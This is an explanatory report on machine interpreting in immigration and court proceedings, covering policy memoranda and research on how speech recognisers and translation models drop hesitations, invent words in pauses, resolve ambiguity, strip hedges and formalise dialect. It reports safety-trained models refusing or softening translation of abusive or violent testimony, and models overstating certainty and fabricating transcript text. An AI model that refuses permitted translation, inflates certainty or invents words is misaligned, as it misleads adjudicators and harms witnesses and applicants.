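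The memorandum is about communication with the public in general, not testimony, and it doesn't require any agency to use machines. But it doesn't define "responsible," set a standard of accuracy or distinguish a notice about office hours from an asylum interview. It calls for the department to phase out "unnecessary" multilingual services and says new guidance will be issued for public comment within 180 days. In the meantime, the department suspended its language-access website (U.S. Department of Justice, *Limited English Proficiency*, 2025).

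The same department runs the immigration courts through its Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR). Two of EOIR's 2025 policy memoranda relate to interpreting, but neither directly covers machine interpreting.

*Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02* (PM 25-20; Owen, 2025) withdrew the language-access guidance the agency had given judges in 2023. Owen, then acting director, argued that the old guidance had wrongly told judges to gather evidence outside court and that judges could handle routine language problems without a script. The memorandum still commits the agency to "providing professional interpretive services in all appropriate cases." That wording seems to favour human interpreters, but it doesn't mention machines or explain which cases are appropriate.

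*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings* (PM 25-40; Owen, 2025) concerns AI in the documents that people file. EOIR has no blanket ban on generative AI and no general duty to disclose it, though individual judges and courts may adopt their own rules with management's approval. The memorandum deals mainly with invented legal citations, but it also warns that lawyers who file erroneous AI-generated content likely violate their professional obligations. That warning could cover a badly translated statement. According to a footnote, EOIR prohibits unauthorised AI services on government equipment, so a judge who used a chatbot on a court laptop to question an applicant might be breaking that rule.

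Even without a disclosure rule, people can't simply file raw machine output in immigration court. A federal regulation, 8 C.F.R. § 1003.33, requires a foreign-language document to come with an English translation and a certificate, signed by the translator, stating that the translation is accurate and the translator is competent. Software can't sign that certificate, but a person could still use it for the first draft, and the safeguard then depends on that person checking the draft properly.

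The Wisconsin Legislature's *SB295* (2025) would have gone much further, letting courts use AI or other machine-assisted translation "in lieu of or in addition to" an interpreter in any civil or criminal proceeding. It also covered municipal courts and contested administrative cases. A court could have replaced a qualified interpreter with software without first asking the person to waive the right to one. The bill set no accuracy test and did not require courts to keep the original audio. It failed on March 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *WI SB295*.

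The Superior Court in Orange County, California, uses machine translation more cautiously. *Navigating AI in court translation*, guidance from the National Center for State Courts, describes the court's system for translating court information and documents, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese. The court customised Microsoft's translation software, hired certified translators and interpreters to check its quality, tracked errors and put disclaimers on the results. The center recommends that other courts take a similar approach by starting with limited uses, telling people when AI has translated something and having certified linguists review the work regularly.

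This kind of review suits documents because a translator can correct a form before anyone relies on it. In a live hearing, the judge hears the translation within seconds, so a qualified person would have to check each sentence immediately, which is much of an interpreter's job. Orange County's experience therefore offers little support for bills like Wisconsin's.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems by their purpose. Under Annex III, a system is high-risk if it is meant to help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence, or to help judges research and interpret facts and law. Developers of these systems must meet requirements that cover accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. The annex doesn't list translation or interpreting by name, so whether such a tool is high-risk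 depends on how closely it is tied to the decision.

Article 6 of the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, such as translating initial documents, an example given in the Act's preamble. The exemption doesn't apply if the system poses a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Software that interprets an asylum interview would be hard to exempt, because the official bases the decision on the words it produces. Software that translates a written statement looks more like the preamble's example, but a single wrong pronoun there can also decide a claim.

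## Why do speech translation systems remove hesitation?

Speech translation systems drop hesitations because developers have mostly trained and tested them to produce clean text. An answer like *Pues... eh... creo que eran dos, no, tres* can lose hesitation at each stage, as software transcribes it, translates the transcript, and reads the translation in a synthetic voice. Some systems keep much more of the hesitation than others.

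### Recognisers learn from tidied transcripts

A speech recogniser learns by matching recordings to transcripts. If most transcripts leave out "uh," the recogniser learns that the sound usually corresponds to no text. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper, now one of the most widely used recognisers, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They did little to standardise the transcripts, so the style varied with whoever wrote them.

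In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained versions of Whisper on different proportions of verbatim and cleaned-up transcripts. When between 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the recogniser sometimes wrote disfluencies down and sometimes left them out, and users could not control which. That may be worse for a court than a recogniser that always drops them, because a transcript with a few "uhs" in it looks verbatim even when others are missing.

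In practice, Whisper usually leaves fillers such as "uh" out of its transcripts. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that, in a set of recordings made to study hesitancy, only 7% of Whisper's transcripts contained any filler words. The timestamps still showed gaps where the fillers had been, so a later program could recover the length of a pause, but not whether the speaker had said "uh" or abandoned a word partway through.

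The speech recogniser often represents a hesitation internally but leaves it out of the transcript. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, examined the internal processing of Qwen3-ASR, a recent recogniser, at 559 points in recorded meetings where someone had said "uh" or "um." The filler was among the five most likely outputs at 77% of these points, usually ranked second or third behind the next real word. The recogniser processes speech in 28 layers. The filler outranked the next word at most of these points in layers 17 to 19, but at only 29% by the last layer. In a separate set of meetings, the recogniser transcribed only 6.6% of the fillers.

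Kim then built an add-on that reads these internal values and inserts the missing fillers without changing any other word. It raised the share of spoken fillers that appeared in the transcript to 74%, and about 93% of the fillers in the output had actually been spoken. The same approach failed for cut-off words and repetitions. When a speaker broke off partway through "probably," the recogniser treated the sound as the whole word from the start, and it merged repeated words into one. A court could use Kim's method to recover the "uh" in "uh, I, I didn't see it," but not the second "I."

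Developers can also train a recogniser to keep disfluencies. Wagner and colleagues added tags that control whether Whisper writes verbatim or clean text. When they trained only the tags, on English, and left the rest of the model unchanged, its score for detecting disfluencies in German rose from 10% to 79%. Transcribers for *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, were told to write down every disfluency and leave grammatical mistakes uncorrected. Clean output is therefore a choice, although verbatim recognisers have weaknesses too. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested the verbatim recogniser CrisperWhisper on 13 speakers. CrisperWhisper transcribed 93% of filled pauses accurately, but it made the most errors on a man whose disfluencies were mostly repeated and interrupted words.

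### Words invented in the pauses

Recognisers can also add words that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship. One speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added several sentences, including "so he killed a number of people."

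Pauses seem to be part of the reason transcripts contain invented text. Recordings that led to it were silent or nearly silent for 29% of their length on average, compared with 26% for the others. The difference is small, but it remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and other characteristics. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia, who pause more, and in 1.2% for the comparison group. The researchers expect the same problem for other people whose speech is more disfluent, including those speaking a second language. Many witnesses also pause a lot, particularly when describing something painful.

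Whisper produces words nobody said because it is partly a language model. When the audio contains little information, it outputs likely text, which is fluent. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested a later version of Whisper on 42 clips of silence with faint background noise. The model wrote words for 61.9% of them and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate with other sounds. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of those recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). These figures aren't error rates for testimony, since the clips contained no speech. In a cascaded system, though, an invented sentence would go on to the translation model, which can't distinguish it from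 a real one.

The problem is partly fixable. After OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that had caused inventions, and only 12 still did. They found no comparable inventions when they tested systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI on those recordings. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a change that cuts inventions on non-speech sound by more than 80%. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful inventions on the *Careless Whisper* recordings, although the software got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

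But some fixes for invented text also remove real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper whose developers had trained it to write nothing when nobody is talking. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it also recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for ordinary Whisper, and produced nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. An interpreting system with that fault might omit a witness's "no, no, no". Zolkepli avoided this by also training on recordings in which people say the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

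Older versions still matter because people use them. Zolkepli reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version of Whisper, and developers use its transcripts to train other recognisers. Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts," which include asylum interviews.

### Translation and scoring that favour clean text

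Even if the recogniser keeps a hesitation, the translation model may drop it. Salesky, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fluent Translations from Disfluent Speech*, explain that most of the text used to train translation software is well-formed writing, which contains few false starts. Engineers therefore used to add a program between recognition and translation to remove disfluencies, which significantly improved the translations.

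Systems that translate directly from audio have no transcript to clean up first, so researchers trained some of them to remove hesitations and other disfluencies as they translate. *Fluent Translations from Disfluent Speech in End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) used recorded Spanish conversations with English translations that kept the speakers' disfluencies. Researchers added a second set of translations without them, so that a system could learn to turn hesitant Spanish into smooth English. The stated aim was clearer and more usable output, which makes sense for someone following a lecture, but court rules forbid interpreters from doing almost exactly this kind of cleanup.

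The usual scores also encourage developers to remove hesitation. Developers rank recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser got wrong, added or left out, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Before calculating it for Whisper in English, Radford and colleagues deleted "hmm," "mm," "mhm," "mmm," "uh" and "um." They wanted to avoid penalising harmless differences in style, but as a result a recogniser could drop every "um" without raising its error rate. They had no such list for other languages, so a Spanish *eh* still counts if the reference transcript includes it. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) notes that a leading public ranking, the Open ASR Leaderboard, still uses Whisper's rules for preparing text, as do NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations.

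The choice of what to delete can even change which product looks best. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial recognisers on the speech of people with aphasia. Whisper scored better than Amazon's recogniser when the researchers cleaned the text lightly, but worse when they cleaned it heavily. The transcripts date from October 2023, when most of the services removed fillers by default and Amazon's did not. A court choosing a recogniser from a published ranking could easily pick one that scores well because the scoring ignored hesitations.

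Mei and colleagues also asked six people with aphasia which style of transcript they preferred. All six chose the cleanest, because it best reflected what they had meant to say. This is a fair reason to offer clean text as a setting. But these people were choosing how to present their own words in everyday use, where nobody would weigh their hesitations as evidence.

Tests of speech translation often treat disfluency as an obstacle too. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, compared the quality of translations from fluent and disfluent speech using this formula:

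Disfluency gap = 100 × (score on fluent speech − score on disfluent speech) ÷ score on fluent speech

A system that scores 80 on fluent speech and 76 on disfluent speech has a gap of 5%, and a small gap counts as good. But a system that deleted every stammer and translated the rest well could have a gap near zero, because the formula only measures whether disfluency disrupts the translation. It doesn't measure whether the listener can tell that the speaker was disfluent.

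Deleting fillers also removes information that other software can use. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) tested a program meant to identify what each utterance was doing in a conversation. Removing just "um," "uh" and "erm" made the program perform worse on one set of recordings. On another, most of the decline came from removing listeners' responses such as "uh-huh." Each comparison rests on a single training run, so the results are suggestive at best.

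### Even voices

If a cascaded system's translation reads "There were three," the synthetic voice has no cue to sound unsure. Systems that work from audio could in principle preserve the speaker's delivery, but Song and Nakamura (2026) report in *PACT* that existing systems of both kinds often have trouble with emotion, tone, rhythm and pauses. Their method uses cues about delivery from the original speech to guide the synthetic voice, and it did best overall in tests between Spanish and English. *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026) points out that researchers still know little about how far the melody and rhythm of speech carry over from one language to another.

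Some developers are working to make the output smoother. *NaturalFlow* (2026) aims to reduce the silences that occur when a simultaneous system speaks in bursts. There is a good case for removing these silences, because the software creates them and a juror could mistake them for the witness's hesitation. Ideally, a system would remove its own pauses and keep the witness's, which requires it to tell them apart.

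### Does it help to skip the transcript?

Two main kinds of model take audio directly, which could avoid the losses that occur in transcription. An *end-to-end* system learns to turn speech straight into translated text. A *SpeechLLM* is a language model with an added component that lets it take in sound. Papi and colleagues tested 22 systems and found cascaded systems the most reliable overall, though the most recent SpeechLLMs matched or beat them in some settings. Those tests mostly measured general translation quality.

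The best evidence on disfluency itself comes from *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (Züfle, Teleki et al., 2026). The study selected 80 utterances with several disfluencies each from Switchboard, a collection of recorded English telephone conversations. The utterances ran from 17 to 212 words and totalled about 25 minutes of audio. Human translators put each one into Arabic, Czech, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin and Spanish, keeping the disfluencies, and a second translator per language checked the result. The resulting dataset of 640 translations is called UH-MAZING. The instructions for the second round told translators that disfluent words "add no meaning," which is the view the study argues against. This probably did little harm, because the task was to find the matching words and mark them.

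The researchers tested cascaded systems that paired a speech recogniser (Whisper or Canary) with a language model (Tower or Llama). They also tested two end-to-end systems (Canary again, and OWSM), two SpeechLLMs (Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Omni), and two commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash). Newer models have replaced both commercial models, so the scores are an outdated guide to what a court could buy now.

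The first step was to measure how much disfluency each recogniser removed while transcribing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also transcribed the audio, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to keep disfluencies.

| Recogniser | False starts and self-repairs removed | Filled pauses removed | Discourse markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2, asked to keep disfluencies | 88% | 70% | 36% |
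| Whisper | 86% | 71% | 32% |
| Canary | 68% | 64% | 26% |
| Gemini | 28% | 18% | 6% |
| Gemini, asked to keep disfluencies | 27% | 16% | 4% |

Every recogniser removed false starts and self-repairs more often than other disfluencies. These are probably the worst ones to lose from testimony, because they can contain facts, like the abandoned "two" in "two, no, three." When asked to keep disfluencies, GPT-5.2 kept many discourse markers but very few false starts. The two commercial models also differ so much that a general claim about what "AI" does with hesitation wouldn't mean much.

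For translation, the researchers scored how well four systems preserved meaning and style, where style meant the presence, type, placement and feel of the disfluencies. GPT-5.2 did this scoring, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Spanish results were typical of the European languages for three of the four systems, while Phi-4 did much worse in Czech and French:

| System | Input | Meaning | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
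| Tower | Human transcript | 85 | 78 |
| Gemini | Audio | 82 | 72 |
| Canary (end-to-end) | Audio | 79 | 40 |
| Phi-4 | Audio | 75 | 63 |

Taking audio directly doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. Canary, which does this, kept most of the meaning, but its style score was about half of Tower's. Tower worked from transcripts in which a person had written down every disfluency, which no live system would have. When it used automatic transcripts instead, its translations into Spanish matched the human ones much less closely. Some of that drop must come from ordinary recognition errors, but it is also consistent with cascaded systems losing a lot of hesitation before translation begins.

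The results for the commercial models complicate this explanation. In all eight languages, both models produced translations closer to the human ones when given automatic transcripts than when given human transcripts. That is hard to explain if a more complete transcript always helps.

### Deletion and false starts

Human annotators also marked errors in the same four systems' output. Of the 3,154 stretches of text they marked, 1,098 were disfluencies that the system had left out, which was the largest single category. Only 446 were cases where a system added a disfluency or used the wrong type.

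The researchers then tested which disfluencies make translation harder. They put disfluencies back into clean transcripts, one type at a time or several together, and had Llama, Tower, Gemini and GPT-5.2 translate the results. Filled pauses and discourse markers had no measurable effect on estimated quality. Whenever the transcript contained false starts or self-repairs, the score fell by about 3 to 4 points.

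This makes sense because a translation model can skip "uh" without losing the sentence's meaning, but it has to identify which part of a false start the speaker abandoned. Losing an "uh" could still do harm, and the score could easily miss it because the scoring software learned mainly from fluent translations and is less sensitive to missing disfluencies.

All the speech in this benchmark was English, and the researchers tested translation into English only from written text. In American and British hearings, most interpreted testimony is spoken in another language and translated into English. Telephone conversations about music or privacy are also a poor match for a frightened person's answers to an official. The study is good evidence that these systems delete disfluencies, but the exact rates may differ in a hearing.

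### Does removing hesitation change the impression?

Züfle and colleagues also asked 18 people what emotions the speakers were conveying. Some heard the audio, some read a transcript with the disfluencies, and others read one without them. Each person judged 40 utterances, never two versions of the same one, and rated the strength of each emotion from 0 to 5. Three people judged each version of each utterance.

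| Measure | Audio | Transcript with disfluencies | Clean transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emotion labels that were negative | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| Average strength of negative emotions | 2.49 | 2.68 | 2.78 |
| Agreement on whether the emotion was mainly positive, negative or neutral | 60.5% | 60.6% | 67.3% |

Removing disfluencies had mixed and very small overall effects on how readers judged emotion, although the researchers conclude that it amplifies negative emotion. People who read the clean transcripts rated negative emotions as slightly stronger, with the largest increases in sadness and fear, but they used a smaller share of negative labels than people who read the disfluent ones.

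The study reports that removing disfluencies shifted perceived negative emotion by as much as 71 percentage points, but that figure also includes the effect of losing the speaker's voice. For that utterance, the share of negative labels was 23% for the audio, 60% for the disfluent transcript and 94% for the clean one, so removing the disfluencies accounts for 34 of the 71 points. A better example is an utterance in which a speaker rambled about self-help seminars. The negative share was 7% for both the audio and the disfluent transcript but 75% for the clean one. With three people per version, though, one unusual reader can change these figures substantially.

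Readers of clean text agreed more often about how the speaker felt, even though they had less information. This finding may matter most for hearings, because an adjudicator who gets a smoothed translation could likewise feel surer about a witness than the original speech justifies. The study measured emotion, not credibility, so this is only a guess.

### Asking for the hesitation back

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to keep disfluencies. Züfle and colleagues added a request to keep "any disfluencies (such as 'um', 'uh', repetitions, and hesitations)" and scored the output from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the human translations. Gemini improved in every language and with every kind of input, by as much as 38.6 points for Hindi from audio. GPT-5.2 mostly improved but got worse in Arabic. Qwen2.5-Omni also improved, while Tower hardly changed. Phi-4 got much worse in most languages,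 and Llama lost up to 17.3 points.

Even where asking the models to keep disfluencies helped, it may have made the translations worse in other ways. When Gemini translated automatic transcripts into Spanish, its match with the human translations rose from 60 to 66, but a separate estimate of translation quality fell from 76 to 72. The estimate for GPT-5.2 fell further, from 78 to 68. Either the models translated the meaning less well when they had to keep the disfluencies, or the estimation software gave the Spanish lower scores because it was disfluent, or both.

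Worked examples looked safer. The researchers included two disfluent utterances and their human translations in the prompt. With Tower, this improved the match by up to 5 points and changed the quality estimate by less than 0.2. Llama showed a similar but smaller gain. Beam search, in which the model compares several candidate translations, also gave better results than always taking the most likely next word. Neither technique requires retraining. However, Tower's 5-point gain came with human transcripts, and neither technique can restore a false start that the speech recogniser has already deleted.

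## What happens to ambiguity, hedges and register in model translation?

When a statement is ambiguous, language models usually pick one meaning and don't mention the others. They also tend to make cautious statements sound more certain and casual speech sound more formal. These changes can happen during translation even when the transcript is accurate. Researchers have tested translation directly for gender and dialect, but most of the evidence on hedges comes from models rewriting English text.

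### When a translator has to choose

Languages differ in what their grammar makes a speaker specify. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he," "she" and "it." If a woman describing violence at home says *O bana vurdu*, the translator normally has to write "He hit me" or "She hit me." If she meant her mother-in-law and the translator writes "he," an asylum officer may think she has accused her husband.

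Mandarin speakers often leave out the subject of a verb. *Bào le jǐng* means someone called the police, and the listener works out from context whether it was the speaker, a relative or a neighbour. English normally needs a subject, and an asylum claim can depend on whether the applicant personally asked the police for help. A translator could leave the caller unstated by writing "The police were called," but mock jurors tended to think less of witnesses whose interpreters used the passive.

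Turkish verb endings can also show how the speaker knows something. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) gives the example of *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü*, "Ahmet saw Ali," which traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed this. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali. English verbs have no such ending, so a translator who writes "Ahmet saw Ali" for both makes hearsay sound like eyewitness evidence. Someone translating the English sentence into Turkish must choose an ending that the speaker never specified.

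### How a 60% chance becomes a fact

A little probability shows why a system reports only one reading. Let x be what the witness said, z a possible reading of it, and y a possible translation. The probability of a translation is then:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) × p(z | x)

The formula multiplies the probability of each reading by the probability of this wording given that reading, then adds the products. It assumes that the wording depends only on the reading.

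Suppose a system assigns a 60% probability to *O bana vurdu* being about a man and 40% to its being about a woman. Suppose also that each reading has only one natural translation:

- p("He hit me") = (1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.4) = 0.6
- p("She hit me") = (0 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.4) = 0.4

A system that outputs only its most probable translation produces "He hit me," and the adjudicator never learns that the system assigned a 40% probability to "She hit me." Even if the system's probabilities are accurate, it will get the attacker's sex wrong in about 40 of every 100 such statements, and the adjudicator won't be able to tell from the wording which ones are wrong.

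A neutral translation would be safer because it is true on both readings, but it is usually less probable than a gendered one because few people would phrase it that way. If English speakers would say "That person hit me" 10% of the time, whichever sex they meant, the probabilities become 0.54 for "He hit me," 0.36 for "She hit me" and 0.10 for "That person hit me."

The system can even output the less likely reading. If it split the male reading's probability of 0.6 evenly between "He hit me" and "He struck me," each would get 0.3, and "She hit me" would be the most probable translation at 0.4.

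Some systems instead choose at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the original example, the pronoun would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the system interpreted the same sentence at two interviews, there would be a 48% chance that the two English records had different pronouns, and the applicant would have to explain the contradiction.

The same calculation applies to words with two senses, such as the *mi jefe* that software translated as "my boss." In a real system, the probabilities come largely from patterns in the training text, which contains nothing about the witness's family or employer.

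### Which reading the models choose

When nothing indicates a person's sex, models mostly use the masculine. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) measured this for the names of professions. Llama 2 and TowerBase used the masculine form about 85% of the time, and a version of Tower tuned to follow instructions used it about 75% of the time. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports the same tendency in every system it tested on translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The systems exaggerated a masculine default already present in their training data.

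Models do much better when the context contains a clue. In *Translate With Care* (2025), Zahraei and Emami tested translation into English from languages without gendered pronouns, including Turkish, Persian and Indonesian. In one Indonesian example, Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and *dia* ("he" or "she") wants to be a professional athlete. A 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89% of cases with such a clue.

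Its score over the whole test was only 36%, because it failed almost all the cases with no clue to gender, where the correct answer was a neutral "one." For example, a Finnish item gives the religions of a king and a queen and then describes one of them without showing which, and the expected English was "One is helpful and kind." That is odd English, so the low score partly reflects a strict test. But a strict test can't explain why GPT-4 and Google Translate also used male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones in sentences about leadership and professional success.

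Models also rarely indicate that they have made a choice. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that left out who or what they were about. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. About half of the 471 were wrong. The study covered question answering, and such comments may be even rarer in translation, where the usual task is to output only the translated sentence.

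Sometimes a model leaves an ambiguity unresolved. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University study* describes a comparison of ChatGPT-4o with professional interpreters on 16 Chinese speeches to the United Nations. When a speaker called vaccines a powerful weapon, the interpreter added a pronoun and said "our powerful weapon," while ChatGPT wrote "a powerful weapon." In another passage, the interpreter said "We need to enhance" the global response, while ChatGPT wrote that joint prevention and control "must be strengthened."

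The researchers preferred the interpreters' versions because they conveyed shared responsibility, but a court might well prefer ChatGPT's. If the Chinese didn't specify who had to act, ChatGPT's passive leaves that open, whereas the interpreters' "we" commits the speaker to an answer. The change from "need to" to "must" is more worrying, since a witness who says "we needed to leave" and one who says "we must leave" may seem to be under different degrees of pressure.

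### How hedges disappear

In the most detailed study of hedges, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase or rewrite single English sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, keeping them in English. Another model then judged which sentence in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. In one case, a report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the rewrite gave it as the explanation.

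The models changed the level of certainty in 12.5% to 75% of the sentences they rewrote, depending on the model and the task. Most raised it about one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. The radiology results are probably the better guide to testimony, because a radiologist, like a witness, describes one particular case. Changes were less common in radiology, at 12.5% to 38%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. On radiology paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of sentences and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 29%.

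Judging certainty is subjective, and the 129 people who checked a sample of the sentences agreed only weakly with each other. The model's judgements matched their average better than a typical person's did, so the model was a reasonable but imprecise way to measure certainty.

When Haiku paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An asylum claim can also be rewritten several times, if software translates a statement, a lawyer tidies it with a chatbot and an official summarises it with another.

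Belem and colleagues also found that certainty changed more often, and usually increased, when the models always took the most likely next word instead of sampling. This fits the arithmetic above. If most people would state a claim without a hedge, the plain assertion is the more probable wording, so a system that favours probable wording will tend to produce it.

Tuning on human preferences may add to this. Developers often train a *reward model* to score answers roughly as people would, then adjust a language model to produce answers that score well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell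 by an average of 22.6%.

Other preference data show the opposite pattern. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined ratings produced by an OpenAI model. In pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A model tuned on those ratings might hedge too much.

Both studies concern a model's uncertainty about its own answers. In translation, the hedge expresses the witness's uncertainty, and a model can be certain that *creo que* means "I think" even when the witness is unsure. A model tuned to avoid sounding unsure might remove both its own hedges and the witness's, but nobody seems to have shown this. Belem and colleagues suggest preference tuning as one possible cause of their results but say they haven't established it.

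Translating a hedge word for word isn't always right either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think" and "maybe," while English speakers more often use moderate ones like "I'm pretty sure." If a model translates every "I think" literally, a Japanese witness may sound less certain in English than they are.

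Turkish verb endings cause a similar difficulty. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 Turkish speakers to complete sentences that reported what someone else had said. Among answers that used either the "witnessed" ending or the hearsay ending, people chose the "witnessed" one 68% of the time when the source was official, such as a text message from the city, and 52% of the time when it was someone like a neighbour. The "witnessed" ending therefore doesn't prove that the speaker saw anything. Given similar sentences, Gemma 3, one of the best-performing models, chose that ending 98.5% of the time for official sources and 89% of the time for the others. The models were completing Turkish sentences, not translating them, but a model that so rarely uses the hearsay ending may also be poor at choosing it when translating into Turkish.

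### Why casual speech comes out formal

Some of the drift towards standard language starts with human translators. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) compared the instructions behind four collections of translated social media posts in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*. All four had translators correct grammar and spelling, and one also had them remove repeated letters and other marks of emphasis. Developers score systems against translations like these, so software that kept a speaker's mistakes, as California's court interpreters must, would lose points.

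Preference tuning then seems to push models further from informal language, at least in chat. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote the same English requests in standard, informal and dialect versions and measured how far the replies matched each style. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all. The score for informal style fell at the preference-tuning stage in all ten groups of models. Between the original model and the tuned one, it fell from 0.42 to 0.01 for Zephyr, but only from 0.02 to 0.01 for another model that had hardly matched informal style to begin with.

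These models could still write in dialect but largely defaulted to standard English. When researchers asked one of them to use African American English, it produced the dialect's features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies. Dialect appeared in fewer than 1% of the prompts in the two collections of tuning data that the researchers checked.

Language models seem to default to polished prose when they translate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety filter that needed realistic slang in many languages, and reports that leading models turned terse or slangy requests into polished sentences. A witness could therefore sound more educated in English than in their own language, as already happens with human interpreters.

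Some models soften or refuse to translate offensive language, which a witness may have to repeat when describing a threat or an assault. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3 with safety training refused to translate some abusive text, while a version tuned for translation refused less in every language. *MultiSlav* (2025) describes an older model that translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish but blocked it in Czech. Refusals were rare in that study (0.55% of translations for GPT-3.5 and 0.12% for PaLM 2), but the blocked sentences concerned subjects such as manslaughter and explosives, which come up much more often in asylum interviews than in general text. Softening is harder to notice than refusal because a listener can't tell when a threat has become milder.

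### Dialect and the Iraqi courtroom study

Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic in writing and formal speech but regional dialects in daily life, which makes Arabic a hard test for translation models. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested translation between English and the Arabic of 15 countries, as well as Standard Arabic. Most models translated dialect into English well. When translating from English, many produced Standard Arabic even when the prompt named a dialect. An Iraqi applicant with little schooling might therefore get questions in a formal language they only partly understand, and the officer might not notice because the answers arrive in good English.

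Witnesses and lawyers in Iraqi courts also switch between Standard and Iraqi Arabic within a single answer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Translation Performance in Diglossic Iraqi Courtroom Discourse* (Mkhlaf and Abdullah, 2026) marks 30 of these switches in 13 utterances from trials on YouTube and compares English translations by ChatGPT and Microsoft Translator.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Microsoft Translator |
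|---|---|---|
| Switches translated correctly | 22 of 30 (73%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Whole utterances translated acceptably | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |

In the most serious example, a defendant said he was innocent, began "because I was not...", stopped, and said he had lost his temper. ChatGPT produced "I am innocent Sir, because I did not lose my nerve." Microsoft Translator produced "Innocent, Sir, because I am not nervous." Both joined the abandoned words to the new sentence, so his admission that he had lost his temper became a denial.

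ChatGPT's Arabic transcript suggests how this happened. It replaced the defendant's Iraqi word for "not" with a standard one and joined the two fragments into one nearly grammatical sentence. ChatGPT also changed a judge's Iraqi *iḥna ninṭi* ("we give") to the standard *naḥnu nuʿṭī*, while Microsoft Translator kept the dialect. The shift to standard language can begin in the transcript, and in the defendant's case it removed the evidence that he had changed what he was saying.

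Other errors affected the evidence. Microsoft Translator changed "I was not in my senses" to "I was conscious," and "he was very late" to "I was very late." It also mistook the Iraqi word for "I," *ani*, for the name Annie. A witness was asked whether he had seen the theft with his own eyes, and ChatGPT turned the question into a statement, "I saw an eyewitness testimony that he had stolen."

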